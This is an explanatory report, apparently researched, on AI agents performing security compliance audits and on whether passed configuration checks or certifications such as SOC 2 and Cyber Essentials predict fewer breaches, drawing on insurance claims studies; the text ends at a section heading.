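# AI agents as compliance auditors: does a passed check mean better security?

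## What does a compliance audit check, and what does an AI agent do in one?

A security compliance audit compares an organisation's systems and procedures with a list of requirements and produces a document that outsiders can use. A hospital that wants to buy payroll software cannot inspect the vendor's servers, so it asks for the vendor's latest audit. Insurers may ask for one before they write a policy, and government agencies may ask before they move data to a cloud service. Until recently, people did nearly all of the work, with some help from scanning software. AI agents, which use language models to carry out a series of steps towards a goal, now gather some of the evidence, judge it and draft findings.

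The basic unit of most audits is the control, a safeguard that the organisation says it has, such as laptop encryption or a recovery plan that staff have rehearsed.

### Who takes part, and who pays

The auditee is the organisation being audited. The relying party is the customer, insurer or regulator who acts on the result. In a typical commercial audit, the auditee chooses and pays the auditor, and the relying party may never speak to the auditor. Many auditees subscribe to a compliance platform, software that connects to their systems, collects evidence and tracks which controls are ready for the audit.

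In the United States, the best-known product of this market is the SOC 2 report, an accounting firm's opinion on a service company's controls. Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* reports that dozens of vendors now sell tools for SOC 2 work. Most of them are not accounting firms and so cannot sign a report, but some refer their clients to firms that can, and they sometimes allude in their marketing to thousands of reports a year. A vendor may therefore collect a subscription from the company being audited and also be the auditor's main source of new business.

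Accountants quoted in the Journal of Accountancy worry that promises of a report within weeks, or even hours, push firms to tick boxes. One complains of reports so alike that only the client's logo changes. These accountants compete with the high-volume firms, and the vendors answer that their tools make SOC 2 cheaper and more accessible. But the audited company pays for the report and wants a clean one soon, while those who would benefit from a harsh report are not the auditor's customers. Independence rules are meant to counter this incentive.

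### Settings, controls and management systems

At its narrowest, an audit checks a single setting on one product. The Center for Internet Security (CIS), a US non-profit, publishes more than 100 CIS Benchmarks covering over 25 vendors' product families. Each benchmark lists recommended secure settings and explains how to check each one. The US military's equivalents are the Security Technical Implementation Guides (STIGs). The *Vendor STIG Process Guide* (2025), from DISA, the defence agency that publishes the STIGs, describes them as configuration guidance for hardening systems against attack. The Department of Defense accepts CIS Benchmarks in place of STIGs for cloud systems at its lowest impact level. PCI DSS, the payment card industry's security standard, lists CIS among its sources of guidance.

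A control is broader than a setting because it can involve people and paperwork as well as machines. Settings often serve as evidence for controls, and NIST, the US standards institute, gives an example of how a control becomes a test of settings. SP 800-53, its catalogue of controls for federal systems, requires authentication to be managed. Someone turns this into a specific check that passwords have at least eight characters, and then into separate automated tests for Windows and Unix. Each step makes the requirement easier to test but covers less of it, so a company can enforce an eight-character minimum while half its staff share one password.

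Other audits examine a management system, which is the organisation's routine for finding its risks, choosing safeguards, assigning responsibility and correcting problems. ISO 27001, the main international standard of this kind, largely lets organisations choose their safeguards, though they must justify what they leave out. Two certified companies can therefore protect themselves quite differently. Germany's IT-Grundschutz, from the Federal Office for Information Security, gives organisations less choice because it combines the same type of management system with a detailed catalogue of safeguards for common components such as servers and offices.

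A company that passed its audit may have shown that its servers have certain settings, that its staff do certain things, or that its managers have an orderly way of deciding what staff should do. The difference also matters for automation, because software can read a setting directly, but much of the evidence for a management system is in documents and conversations.

### The SOC 2 report

SOC 2 is an audit of controls in one or more of five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. The audited organization's management picks the categories. According to KPMG's *SOC2* (2025), management also identifies the services and the system to examine, sets the period, and decides whether to include outside suppliers such as a cloud host. Management makes all these choices before the auditor starts.

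The Department of Labor's *Comparison of SOC 1®, SOC 2®, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022) lists the contents of the finished report. Management is responsible for the first half, although the audit firm Linford & Co notes that the auditor often drafts the system description for the client to review. In those cases, auditors give an opinion on their own text.

| Part of a Type II report | Who is responsible | Content |
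|---|---|---|
| System description | Auditee's management | The service, the system behind it and its controls |
| Assertion | Auditee's management | A written statement that the description is fair and that the controls were well designed and worked |
| Opinion | Accounting firm | The firm's own conclusion on the same points |
| Tests and results | Accounting firm | What the auditor tested and what came of it |

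In a SOC 2 examination, the auditor considers whether a company's controls gave reasonable assurance that it kept its own service commitments and met its system requirements, judged against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). Because those commitments differ between companies, there is no universal pass mark. According to Journal of Accountancy, SOC 2 examinations never use the word "compliance", though it is common in vendors' advertising. Use of the report is restricted to readers who know enough about the system to interpret it.

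A Type I report gives the auditor's opinion on the design of controls at one date, while a Type II report also covers their operation over a period. Suppose a payroll software company has a control that requires it to close the accounts of departing staff within 24 hours. The design is sound if following the procedure would achieve this. It is unsound if the personnel department tells the IT team about departing employees but nobody tells it about contractors, because contractors' accounts would stay open even if the team followed the procedure perfectly. A well-designed control can still fail in operation, for example if the only administrator who knows the procedure is on holiday for a month.

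An alert auditor would catch the missing contractors in a Type I audit but could not catch the holiday. KPMG notes that newcomers often begin with a readiness assessment or a Type I report before moving on to Type II. Some engagements take as little as twelve weeks. Reports usually come out 30 to 45 days after the audit period ends, so even a new Type II report describes past conditions.

### One rule, from its text to a line in a report

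One CIS benchmark rule, for example, forbids logging in as root over SSH. SSH is the program administrators use to log in to a server remotely, and root is the Unix account with full control of the system. The security company Tenable reproduces the rule in *5.1.22 Ensure sshd PermitRootLogin is disabled*. Administrators must log in under their own accounts before taking on root's powers, which leaves a record of who did what. To comply, an administrator adds the line `PermitRootLogin no` to a configuration file, above any "Include" or "Match" entries.

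O'Reilly's *Ensuring SSH root login is disabled* describes an older version of the benchmark, in which the auditor ran a search that printed the line whether its value was yes or no, and then had to read it. Artifact Expressions' *Unix*, part of the documentation for a language used to write CIS checks, describes an automated test for settings of this type. The test opens `/etc/ssh/sshd_config`, finds the first text that matches a pattern, extracts the value and compares it with the expected one. If they agree, the rule passes.

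The result then goes into a report. In the military version, DISA publishes STIG checks in machine-readable form, and the U.S. Navy offers the public a free scanner that can run them. Users can import the scan into a checklist that marks each item Open, Not a Finding or Not Reviewed. According to Cingulara's *What is a SCAP Scan*, organisations use these checklists as evidence when they seek permission to put a system into operation. In a SOC 2 report, the same result might support a line like "Inspected SSH configuration for a sample of servers; no exceptions noted".

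The text match can pass while the server still allows root login. Suppose the configuration file begins with an Include entry that pulls in a second file, where someone has set the option to "yes". SSH uses the first value it reads, so root can log in, but a test that searches only the main file finds the right line and passes. A Match entry lower down can also allow root login from selected addresses. Or an administrator may have corrected the file without restarting the service, which keeps using the old value. Better tests catch some of these problems. SSH can print the combined settings from all its files, and the most direct test is to try logging in as root.

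None of these tests checks whether the rule achieves its purpose, though. If root login is off and six administrators share one ordinary account, the test correctly passes, but the log still does not show which of them did what.

The check on access keys, the credentials that programs use to reach Amazon's cloud, has a similar gap. CIS recommends replacing these keys at least every 90 days to shorten the time in which a stolen key is useful, according to Tenable's *2.12 Ensure access keys are rotated every 90 days or less*. The automated test in AWS's *access-keys-rotated* goes by a key's age, so a key created yesterday passes even if an engineer accidentally published it the same day. The test also leaves out the keys of the root user, the most powerful user in the account. Yet AWS maps the result to seven requirements in three other frameworks, including SP 800-53 and PCI DSS, so the same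 measurement of age can be used as evidence in several audits.

A report made of such lines can mislead a relying party even if every line is accurate. Checkbox assurance is a favourable audit result that shows the system passed the listed checks but not that it resists attack. A result can be checkbox assurance even when everyone involved was honest.

Dudley and Burke (2026), in *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft’s Cloud Was “a Pile of Shit.”*, reported that a US government programme authorised a large Microsoft cloud product although reviewers could not vouch for the product's security. Microsoft had for years failed to explain fully how it protects data moving between servers. The authorisation therefore gave agencies little information about whether the product was secure.

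### What an agent does, step by step

Most accounts of agents in audits come from firms that sell audits. The outline below draws on *AI In SOC 2 Audits* (Sakhaev, 2025), written for the accounting firm PKF Antares, and on EY's *Agentic AI*. Both describe what agents can or will do, but neither reports a test of how well they do it. The outline uses the payroll company and its 24-hour rule for closing accounts as an example.

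The work starts with scope. Management has chosen the system and the period, and an agent can help by listing the applications and matching each control to the criteria it is meant to satisfy. Sakhaev maintains that people must still decide which systems and risks are significant enough to include. Mistakes at this stage are hard to repair later because testing cannot find a fault in a system that was left out of scope.

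The agent then collects evidence. Auditors used to ask for dozens of screenshots and spreadsheets, but a compliance platform can connect to the client's systems and pull the records automatically. In this case, the personnel system provides a list of people who have left, and the login system provides the time each account was closed. The agent should also check that the list is complete, which auditors call testing the population. If the personnel system holds only employees, the sample will leave out contractors.

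Some of the testing needs no AI. A short script can calculate how long the company took to close each account and report, for example, that it closed 39 of 40 within 24 hours and the other after nine days. Anyone can rerun the script on the same records and get the same result.

The language model becomes useful with the fortieth account. A ticket may explain that the employee stayed on as an adviser and a manager agreed to the extension. The agent has to find and read the ticket, check whether the written policy allows extensions, and decide whether the control failed or the exception was permitted. No fixed test covers this kind of judgement, which also comes up whenever the evidence is prose, such as a recovery plan, the minutes of a risk meeting, or a supplier's contract.

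Next the agent drafts a finding that names the control, the evidence, the test and the result. An auditor reviews the draft, and the accounting firm signs the report. Sakhaev stresses that the standard of evidence is the same when AI does the work, and that auditors must corroborate its output in the usual ways, by asking people, watching them work, inspecting records and redoing the procedure themselves.

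The value of that final review depends on what reaches the reviewer. EY describes an "orchestrator", a program that assigns tasks to several agents, gathers their results and could pass only unresolved items to the human team while recording every action. This saves a lot of time, but if an agent wrongly accepts the ticket about the fortieth account, the item counts as resolved and no person looks at it. A reviewer who sees only escalated items can correct false alarms but will seldom find problems the agents missed. EY also expects the client's and auditor's agents to exchange requests and evidence automatically, which would remove people from another part of the process.

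With an ordinary scanner, the people who write the benchmark decide in advance what the scanner will look at and what counts as a pass, and the scanner applies their rules identically to every machine. An agent makes some of these decisions during the audit, such as which record to open next, whether a document is good enough, and whether to ask for more. This lets it handle evidence that no scanner can use, but two runs over the same files may end differently, and the rule behind a pass may not be written down anywhere. Most products will probably combine the two, using scripts to check settings and a model to assess documents, and a relying party would want to know which of them produced a given result.

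### How many audits use AI

*Startup Petual raises $25 million for its AI tools* (Grigera Naón, 2026) cites a Deloitte survey from May in which 4% of companies said they use AI to test controls and 58% said they plan to. The survey concerned the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the US law that makes public companies test their financial controls every year, so it is only a rough guide to security audits. The average programme took about 20,000 hours, and 56% of companies felt pressure to cut its cost. That pressure probably applies to security audits too. Petual, a start-up whose software does Sarbanes-Oxley testing, told Fortune in December 2026 that it has more than 50 public companies as customers.

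Sakhaev cites a much higher figure, from a 2025 survey by Panterra Research and AuditBoard, which sells compliance software. In that survey, 72% of organisations with advanced compliance programmes were "embedding" AI across risk and compliance work. Both numbers can be right, because the 72% covers only the most advanced organisations, and embedding AI could mean that someone summarises policies with a chatbot. Testing a control is much more specific, and the 4% is the better guide to how often AI did it in the companies surveyed. Neither number measures the share of SOC 2 reports in which an agent judged the evidence.

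### FedRAMP 20x

The US government is meanwhile changing the kind of evidence it asks for. FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, vets cloud services for federal agencies. Its older process, Rev5, relies on long written descriptions of controls. Teuscher (2025), who took part in the first pilot of the replacement, FedRAMP 20x, argues in the field report *Automating the RMF* that this manual, point-in-time approach could not keep up with how companies now build cloud software. FedRAMP 20x replaces the traditional controls with "Key Security Indicators" and calls for continuously refreshed, machine-readable evidence. In the second pilot, from November 2025 to March 2026, providers had to address every indicator and, according to AWS, automate the validation of at least 70% of them.

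The new rules come closer than a configuration scan to testing whether a safeguard works. FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) uses a firewall as its example. The provider first verifies that the blocking rules are in place, then validates that the firewall is blocking traffic, for instance with figures on what it blocked and let through. Assessors must examine the measures technically, including the underlying code where appropriate, and may not rely on documents or screenshots alone. For the SSH rule, this would mean attempting a root login rather than searching a text file.

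The indicators themselves are less concrete than that example. FedRAMP presents them as measures of outcomes, but many of the entries in its *Key Security Indicators* (2026) require only that the provider "persistently" review something, such as its network restrictions, its incident procedures or its executives' support. A provider can do this and still have a badly configured firewall. Other indicators are stronger, such as the one that calls for continual testing of the ability to recover from incidents. In its account of the second pilot, FedRAMP (2026) wrote that the approach frees security teams from "checkbox compliance", but that is hard to take at face value because it also reported that assessors were unsure how deep and broad their testing had to be.

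20x is now in regular use, though on a small scale. FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) announced the end of the pilot-only stage on June 25, 2026, and set June 11, 2027 as the last day for new Rev5 applications. The programme also published its rules in a machine-readable format and in a version for use with AI agents. The rules call for automation, but not for AI in particular. *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* (Will, 2026) reported that by November 3 the AI company Perplexity had become the first to earn a full certification in Class C, roughly the old "moderate" level. Seven products held the entry-level Class A, about two dozen more had pilot certifications in Classes B and C, and nearly 100 had begun the process.

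Providers in Classes B to D must undergo an independent FedRAMP assessment every year, but this is optional for Class A. A Class A applicant can instead rely on an assessment under another framework, such as a complete SOC 2 Type II report (FedRAMP, 2026). The weaknesses of a hurried SOC 2 report can therefore carry over into a federal certification unless FedRAMP's own reviewers catch them.

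## Do systems that pass configuration checks suffer fewer breaches?

Systems that pass configuration checks probably do suffer fewer breaches, but nobody seems to have measured this directly. No public study appears to compare the share of CIS Benchmark or STIG rules that an organisation passes, or its score on a cloud equivalent, with its later breaches or insurance claims. Such a study would not be hard to design. An insurer could record each client's pass rate at the start of a policy, wait two years, and compare the claims of clients with high and low rates, allowing for size and industry. Hanson and Straub (2026) propose security audits as a potential answer to insurers' difficulty in assessing risk, but published claims data contain little information about audits.

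The closest substitute is Cyentia's *The State of Noncompliance in Cyber Risk Management*, produced with the ratings company RiskRecon. Cyentia matched problems found in external scans of tens of thousands of organisations to requirements in nine standards, including ISO 27001 and PCI DSS. Organisations that failed more of these checks also had more high-risk security problems per machine. This is mildly reassuring, but both numbers come from the same scans, so some agreement was likely, and not every security problem leads to a breach. At least 99.4% of the organisations had one or more problems under each standard, so a simple pass or fail would have barely distinguished between them.

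The best available evidence therefore concerns individual controls, and most of it comes from insurers and brokers.

### Eighteen studies of individual controls

Woods and Seymour (2024), in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy*, reviewed 18 studies, 11 from industry and seven from academia. Each study had to cover real systems facing real attackers and relate security measures to an outcome that matters to the organisation. Industry studies mostly used insurance claims or ransomware incidents, while academic studies tended to use earlier signs of trouble, such as infected machines. Woods and Seymour extracted 128 variables, but the studies measured controls too differently to average the results, so they looked for controls that repeatedly ranked near the top across studies.

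Two factors predicted incidents. The stronger was an organisation's attack surface, meaning everything an attacker could reach and try to break into. The other was patch cadence, the speed at which an organisation installs security updates. Both findings are encouraging for configuration benchmarks, since many benchmark rules are meant to shrink the attack surface by closing ports and switching off services that nobody needs.

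None of the 18 studies was a randomised trial. Most compared organisations that had a control with organisations that did not, and the two groups may differ in many other ways. Banks, for example, invest heavily in security and still suffer many attacks because criminals target them more. Most of the industry studies also left out details of their methods.

Both authors worked for Coalition, a US cyber insurer whose claims report is one of the 18 studies. Woods started there in January 2023, alongside a lectureship at Edinburgh, according to The Org's *Daniel Woods*, and Seymour wrote about joining Coalition in June 2023, before the journal received the paper that August. The paper declares no conflict of interest. Woods and Seymour discuss commercial bias in general and are reassured that the measures that came out best, patching and hardening, are hard to sell. That is partly fair, but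 Coalition includes continuous monitoring and security alerts in its policies, so a finding that attack surface matters most may suit it.

### What a "yes" is worth

Among the review's results on insurance claims, the largest effect comes from Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*, a 2023 report by the insurance broker. In Woods and Seymour's summary, organisations that used hardening techniques were 5.58 times less likely to make a cyber insurance claim. Marsh McLennan matched clients' answers to a security questionnaire with US claims from November 2020 to November 2021, and for each question calculated a "signal strength":

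signal strength = P(claim, given a "no") ÷ P(claim, given a "yes")

A value above 1 means that firms without the control filed claims more often. The 5.58 is for a single question about whether the firm's configuration tools enforce settings and reapply them to its systems. This question is the closest measure in the claims data to a configuration benchmark, although a firm could answer yes while enforcing poor settings.

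However, 96% of firms answered yes, so the figure compares nearly all of them with a small and probably unusual group. A few incidents in that group could change the result a lot. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 1,000 firms answered and that 3% of those saying yes had a claim. A ratio of 5.58 would then mean that about seven of the 40 firms saying no had one. If four had one, the ratio would be 3.3, and if ten did, it would be 8.3.

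Marsh McLennan also tested each control without accounting for a firm's other controls, and warns readers not to multiply the ratios because the controls tend to occur together. A company that cannot keep its settings in place is likely to be slow at patching and careless with administrator accounts too. The 5.58 ratio may therefore reflect general competence as much as hardening.

Other results also suggest this. Firms that aimed to patch "high" severity flaws within seven days had a signal strength of 2.19, but for the more dangerous "critical" flaws the figure was only 1.57. Fixing the less dangerous flaws is unlikely to prevent more attacks. A likelier explanation is that the firms with the high-severity target were unusually well run, since only 24% of firms set it, against 53% for the critical one. Woods and Seymour give another example, from a study of ransomware victims. Among victims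 that used multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, 69% paid the ransom, compared with 81% of the others. MFA doesn't help a company rebuild its systems after an attack, so it was probably a marker of better management.

The 5.58 is still useful to an insurer. If firms that answer "no" file claims more often, the insurer can charge them more without knowing why. The reason matters to an auditee that wants to know what buying the tool will do, and to a relying party that wants to know whether a vendor became safer by turning a "no" into a "yes" before its audit.

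### The puzzle of multi-factor authentication

Results for MFA vary widely between studies. A study of Microsoft accounts found that it cut the risk of compromise by 99%, and a study of Google accounts found that a prompt on the user's device stopped 94% of attacks that began with phishing. But of the eleven controls that Woods and Seymour count in the Marsh McLennan study, MFA had the weakest link with claims.

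In Marsh McLennan's detailed figures, requiring MFA for remote access had a signal strength of 1.25, but requiring it for administrators scored 0.85 and for the most sensitive systems 0.84. Marsh McLennan treats a score below 1 as no discernible effect, though taken literally, these two scores mean that firms with those protections filed claims slightly more often. Some firms may also have adopted MFA because attackers had already broken in or were likely to try. Firms that answered yes to all three questions did better than those without these protections, with a score of 1.44.

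The account studies and the claims study can both be right, because they measure different things. Suppose a company has 500 accounts and has turned on MFA for 480 of them. Those 480 may be 99% safer, but an attacker who has the password for one of the other 20 can log in without MFA. The company will still answer yes on a questionnaire about MFA, and an auditor who tests 25 accounts at random has about a one in three chance of finding none of the 20.

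The type of MFA also matters. In *Effectiveness of Security Controls*, a presentation to US insurance regulators, Seymour and Woods (2024) reported that text-message codes were 41% less effective than an authenticator app at protecting Microsoft accounts with leaked passwords. In the Google study, text-message codes stopped all of the automated attacks but only 76% of the targeted ones. Marsh McLennan's clients may be larger companies that face more determined attackers, which would also reduce the benefit of MFA.

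### How well, rather than whether

Woods and Seymour conclude from results like these that how an organisation implements a control seems to matter more than whether it has the control. They doubt that laws requiring particular controls will reduce risk much, and would rather see governments help organisations maintain their systems, for example by publishing lists of the flaws that attackers are using.

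The conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it partly reflects how the controls were measured. When nearly every firm has a control, researchers can't distinguish firms by whether they have it, however useful it may be. Seat belts would also look unimportant in a study where 99% of drivers wore them. In addition, the biggest effect in Marsh McLennan's table came from a yes-or-no question, although it was about a continuing process of reapplying settings, which fits the conclusion better than a question about owning a product would.

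Newer broker data are consistent with this. According to Risk & Insurance's *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk* (2025), Marsh McLennan found that the share of clients with endpoint detection and response (EDR), software that watches laptops and servers for signs of attack, rose from 82% in 2023 to 91% in 2025. The share with a target time for patching critical flaws rose from 53% to 89%, although the 2023 figure counted only targets of seven days or less and the 2025 figure may include longer ones. Multi-factor authentication (MFA) was close to universal. Having these controls therefore no longer distinguished a client from most others.

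Differences in how well firms implemented controls were still linked to breach risk. Marsh McLennan's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) reports that each 25-point increase in the percentage of computers covered by EDR was associated with a 10% lower likelihood of a breach. If those reductions compound, a company with full coverage would be about 27% less likely to suffer a breach than one with 25% coverage. Phishing-resistant MFA was associated with a 9% lower likelihood than other kinds of MFA, and regular breach exercises with a 13% lower likelihood of a serious incident. Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity signals* (2025) adds that EDR was more effective when firms set it to block attacks, and that automated patching was more strongly linked to good outcomes than relying on standard severity scores alone.

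These effects are much smaller than 5.58 and more believable, but they are still correlations. The ranking of controls is also somewhat uncertain, because two versions of the press release differ. The version on the broker's website lists network hardening first and incident planning fifth. The version Marsh McLennan issued through Business Wire omits hardening and lists incident planning fourth.

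Insurance claims from 2025 show that having a security control is not always enough. At-Bay's *InsurSec Report 2026* (2026) covers a wave of attacks by Akira, a criminal group that encrypts victims' files and demands payment. Of the policyholders that Akira hit, 60% had a leading endpoint detection and response (EDR) product. The only ones that avoided full encryption had such a product and also paid for people to monitor it around the clock. Two-thirds of the attacks came at night or on weekends, when an alert does little good if nobody is watching. A questionnaire item on EDR would not have distinguished the EDR users who had this monitoring from those who didn't.

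At-Bay sells round-the-clock monitoring, so it has an interest in this comparison. The 60% figure is also hard to interpret without knowing what share of all At-Bay's policyholders had a leading EDR product. If 60% did, they were as likely to be victims as other policyholders, but if 90% did, they were much less likely. At-Bay does not give that share, and its published comparison does not include how many victims with monitoring had their data encrypted anyway.

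Many organisations may not know how good their own controls are. A security adviser quoted in Resilience's *2026 Midyear Cyber Risk Report* (2026) says that every client knows MFA is required, but few can say with confidence what share of their privileged accounts use it. An audit that reported this share would be more informative than one that reported a pass. Automated auditing has an advantage here over asking for a policy and a few screenshots, because software can often count the accounts directly.

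### Big targets

An organisation's size may predict breaches better than its security does. In one study that Woods and Seymour reviewed, the number of internet addresses and domains a web-hosting provider managed explained 71% of the variance in abuse, such as phishing sites on its servers. Adding dozens of security indicators to the model explained only another 3%.

Much of the 71% is arithmetic, because a provider with a million websites will host more phishing pages than one with a thousand, even if both are equally careful. Customers also control part of a hosted website's security, and Seymour and Woods note that customers' hardening efforts, taken together, were associated with less malware and phishing. The 3% is therefore a poor estimate of what a provider would gain by improving its security. Still, a study that ignored size could easily attribute a small provider's clean record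 to good settings.

Larger companies also make cyber insurance claims more often. Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Claims Frequency Rises but Severity Falls as Businesses Improve Defensive Posture* gives figures from Coalition's 2026 claims report, in which 5.72% of businesses with revenue above $100 million made a claim, against 1.21% of those below $25 million. At-Bay's claim rate for companies with revenue between $100 million and $500 million was more than six times the rate for its smallest clients. Larger companies have more staff to deceive and more machines to attack, and they are worth more to an extortionist.

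A relying party should therefore be careful about comparing vendors by pass rate. A large payroll company that passes 98% of its checks may be more likely to suffer a breach than a ten-person rival that passes 80%. The pass rate is more useful for comparing companies of similar size, or for tracking one company over time.

### Why mapping checks to attacks does not settle it

Another argument that checks work does not need breach data. CIS's Community Defense Model starts from a public catalogue of attacker techniques, identifies those that matter for common kinds of attack, and works out which CIS safeguards should defend against each. CIS also maps benchmark rules to the techniques they are meant to hinder. For example, the rule against logging in as root over SSH makes it harder to use a stolen or guessed root password.

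This is useful for design because it can reveal a technique that no rule addresses, or a rule that addresses very little. But it only describes what a safeguard should do if it is in place everywhere and works as intended. It does not show how often that is true, whether attackers will switch to another technique, or how many breaches the rule prevents. A company could cover nine of the ten techniques in a typical attack and still lose its data through the tenth, or cover only one and be safe because the attack could not succeed without it.

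Woods and Seymour describe a test of the British government's Cyber Essentials scheme, a short list of basic controls. Researchers invented four companies and drew 200 vulnerabilities at random from a list of ten thousand. Of these, 137 could have affected the companies, and on paper the controls at least partly dealt with 98.5% of those. This method can overstate how well the controls work in practice. The researchers assumed that companies install patches on time, which many do not. They also chose vulnerabilities at random, whereas attackers pick the ones that give the best return for their effort, and only about 5% are ever exploited.

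Mappings can nevertheless come to be treated as evidence as others reuse them. Indiana University's Center for Applied Cybersecurity Research complains in *Applying a Practical, Evidence-Based Approach to Cybersecurity Controls* that standards present long lists of controls without showing that they work. To build a shorter list for local governments, it looked for "gold standard" studies and scored each CIS safeguard by how many of them supported it. One of the three studies that qualified was the Community Defense Model, which the centre chose because CIS had published its method. That is a sensible requirement, but the mapping still contains no data on outcomes. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Cyber Security Cost Effectiveness for Business Risk Reduction* (2022) has a similar limit, because its estimate that improving four CIS controls, including secure configuration, would cut risk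 by 7% to 35% comes from modelled scenarios.

Real attacks are a better starting point. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Putting the Blueprint for Ransomware Defense to the Test* (2023) reviewed 38 ransomware attacks in Resilience's claims and judged that proper implementation of 40 CIS safeguards could have prevented 68% of them. That figure depends on a judgement about what would have happened and on what counts as proper implementation. It also leaves out companies that were never successfully attacked, some of which may have neglected the same safeguards, so it can't show how much the safeguards changed the odds of a successful attack.

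### Which checks carry predictive weight

The most informative checks are about what an attacker can reach from the internet. Seymour and Woods list several comparisons from Coalition's claims reports:

| What the business had | Likelihood of a claim | Coalition report |
|---|---|---|
| Cisco ASA device exposed to the internet | 4.7 times as high | 2024 |
| Software its maker no longer supports | 3.7 times as high | 2023 |
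| Fortinet device exposed to the internet | 3 times as high | 2023 |
| Remote desktop access exposed to the internet | 2.5 times as high | 2024 |
| One unresolved critical vulnerability | 33% higher | 2023 |

The Cisco and Fortinet devices provide virtual private networks (VPNs), which let staff reach a company's internal systems from outside. Later data also link VPN devices to higher risk. At-Bay's *Performance of email security slips as email-related cyber incidents increase 30%* found that businesses running a VPN on their own premises were nearly four times as likely to suffer ransomware as those with a cloud VPN or none. In 2025, attackers got in through VPNs in 73% of At-Bay's ransomware cases, up from 38% in 2023, and a third of all ransomware claims involved one manufacturer, SonicWall. A perfectly configured device may still be a bad risk if its software has flaws that criminals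 know how to exploit. Benchmark rules can miss this because they mostly don't assess the choice of product.

The size of these effects will change. Criminals may target a product because it is popular rather than because it is weak, and they can move on to another. Seymour and Woods also point out that when insurers discover a risky product, they avoid clients that use it or make them take precautions, which weakens the effect in later data. A checklist based on last year's claims could be out of date by the time an auditor applies it.

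A study by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re found that patching speed was the best technical predictor of claims, and two studies by Marsh and security-rating companies ranked it second. Patching speed is harder to improve at the last minute than a single setting, because it reflects months of work. An auditor learns more from how long each of the past year's critical patches took than from checking that every server is fully patched on one day.

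Single settings are much weaker predictors. Woods and Seymour found that details of individual network protocols had limited predictive value, while scores that combined many details did better. Bitsight, a security-rating company, reports that Marsh McLennan found 14 Bitsight measures, including the overall rating, correlated significantly with clients' incidents from 2018 to 2021. The pass rate on a long benchmark is also a combined score, so it might well have some predictive value even if most of the benchmark's rules do not. For small businesses in particular, secure settings may deserve more attention than they get. *Calibrating Secure by Design With the Risks Faced by Small Businesses* (Seymour and Woods, 2025) uses data on more than 90,000 US firms to argue that guiding small firms towards secure configurations matters more than eliminating software vulnerabilities.

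Liu and colleagues (2015), in *Cloudy with a Chance of Breach*, came closest to predicting breaches from misconfigurations. They collected 258 features of organisations' networks that anyone can measure from outside. Some were signs of poor management, such as misconfigured servers for DNS, the internet's address book. Others were signs of malicious activity already under way, such as spam coming from the network. They trained and tested a classifier with more than 1,000 incident reports. It caught 90% of the organisations that had an incident and wrongly flagged 10% of the others. Because the features included malicious activity, this accuracy can't be attributed to misconfiguration alone.

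Even that level of accuracy would not be enough to judge a single company. If 2% of organisations have a reported incident in a given year, then among 1,000 organisations the classifier would flag 18 of the 20 that have one and 98 of the 980 that do not. Only about one in six flagged organisations would have an incident. Those odds are useful to an insurer with thousands of policies, but of little use to a hospital choosing one payroll vendor.

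Some losses have causes that configuration checks mostly can't detect. Resilience, whose clients have average revenue of about $2 billion, traced 85.3% of its losses in the first half of 2026 to social engineering, in which criminals trick people into giving them money or access. Known vulnerabilities accounted for 7.0%. These shares vary widely over time because a few large claims dominate them. Failures at clients' suppliers, for example, made up 81.5% of losses in early 2024 and 2.3% two years later. The shares also depend on how an insurer classifies an attack. If an employee installs a fake update that steals a password, and a criminal uses it to log in to a VPN, one insurer may record deception and another remote access. At-Bay's finding that no ransomware claim in 2025 began with email may therefore conflict less with Resilience's figures than it seems to.

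The evidence supports auditors giving the most weight to checks for internet exposure, unsupported software and slow patching, followed by measures of how much of the organisation a control covers. A single internal setting, such as the SSH rule, deserves much less weight unless the server is exposed or especially valuable. A plain pass rate does not reflect these differences, because it counts a remote desktop open to the whole internet as one failed rule among hundreds.

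## Do certified organisations suffer fewer breaches?

Most relying parties see only a certificate or an auditor's report, not a pass rate, and have to decide how much they can infer from it about the risk of a breach. The raw figures look excellent for Cyber Essentials, the British certificate in basic security. According to the UK government's *Cyber Essentials 10 years on* (2024), a minister's speech, organisations with the certificate are 92% less likely to make a cyber insurance claim than those without it.

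It is much harder to say how much of that gap the certificate causes, because organisations mostly choose whether to seek one, and those that do may differ from the rest in other ways that affect their claims. Researchers who study security spending face the same problem, and some have found that better-protected firms had more breaches.

### How protection can go with more breaches

One cause is reverse causation. A firm that suffers a breach in March may buy new defences in April. If it fills in a survey in December, it will report both good security and a breach, and its answers will not show which came first.

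The other cause is that attractive targets buy more protection. Suppose a tool halves every firm's risk of a breach. A bank's risk is 40% without the tool and 20% with it, and 900 of 1,000 banks have it. A bakery's risk is 10% without the tool and 5% with it, and only 100 of 1,000 bakeries have it. The 1,000 firms with the tool will have 185 breaches, and the 1,000 firms without it will have 130. Anyone who compared the two groups without separating banks from bakeries would conclude that the tool does harm.

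*SoK: Quantifying cyber risk* (Woods and Böhme, 2021) shows how simple comparisons produce this kind of result, in which more security spending or more diligent updating is associated with more compromises. It proposes a causal model to avoid the problem, which *More Security, less Harm?* (von Skarczinski, Dreissigacker and Teuteberg, 2022) explains in plain terms. Harm requires only a threat, but security weakens the threat's effect and exposure strengthens it. Exposure covers both the number of ways into a firm's systems and the value of what an intruder would find there. The banks in the example above face more threat and have more exposure, so a study that measures neither will wrongly attribute the effects of both to the tool.

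Nobody can measure a firm's security directly, so the model treats it as a hidden quantity that researchers infer from several indicators, such as patching speed and the number of open ports. Woods and Böhme report that once studies account for threat and exposure, security helps explain which firms are compromised, especially in studies that use several indicators. A certificate is only one indicator, and a firm either holds it or doesn't. However, *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* notes that Woods and Böhme also concluded that the evidence available at the time could not show which security measures effectively reduce harm.

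Selection bias can make certificates look more or less effective than they are. They will look more effective if the firms that volunteer are already careful and so have few breaches, and less effective if firms seek certification after an attack or because they hold data that their customers worry about.

### A survey of Israeli firms

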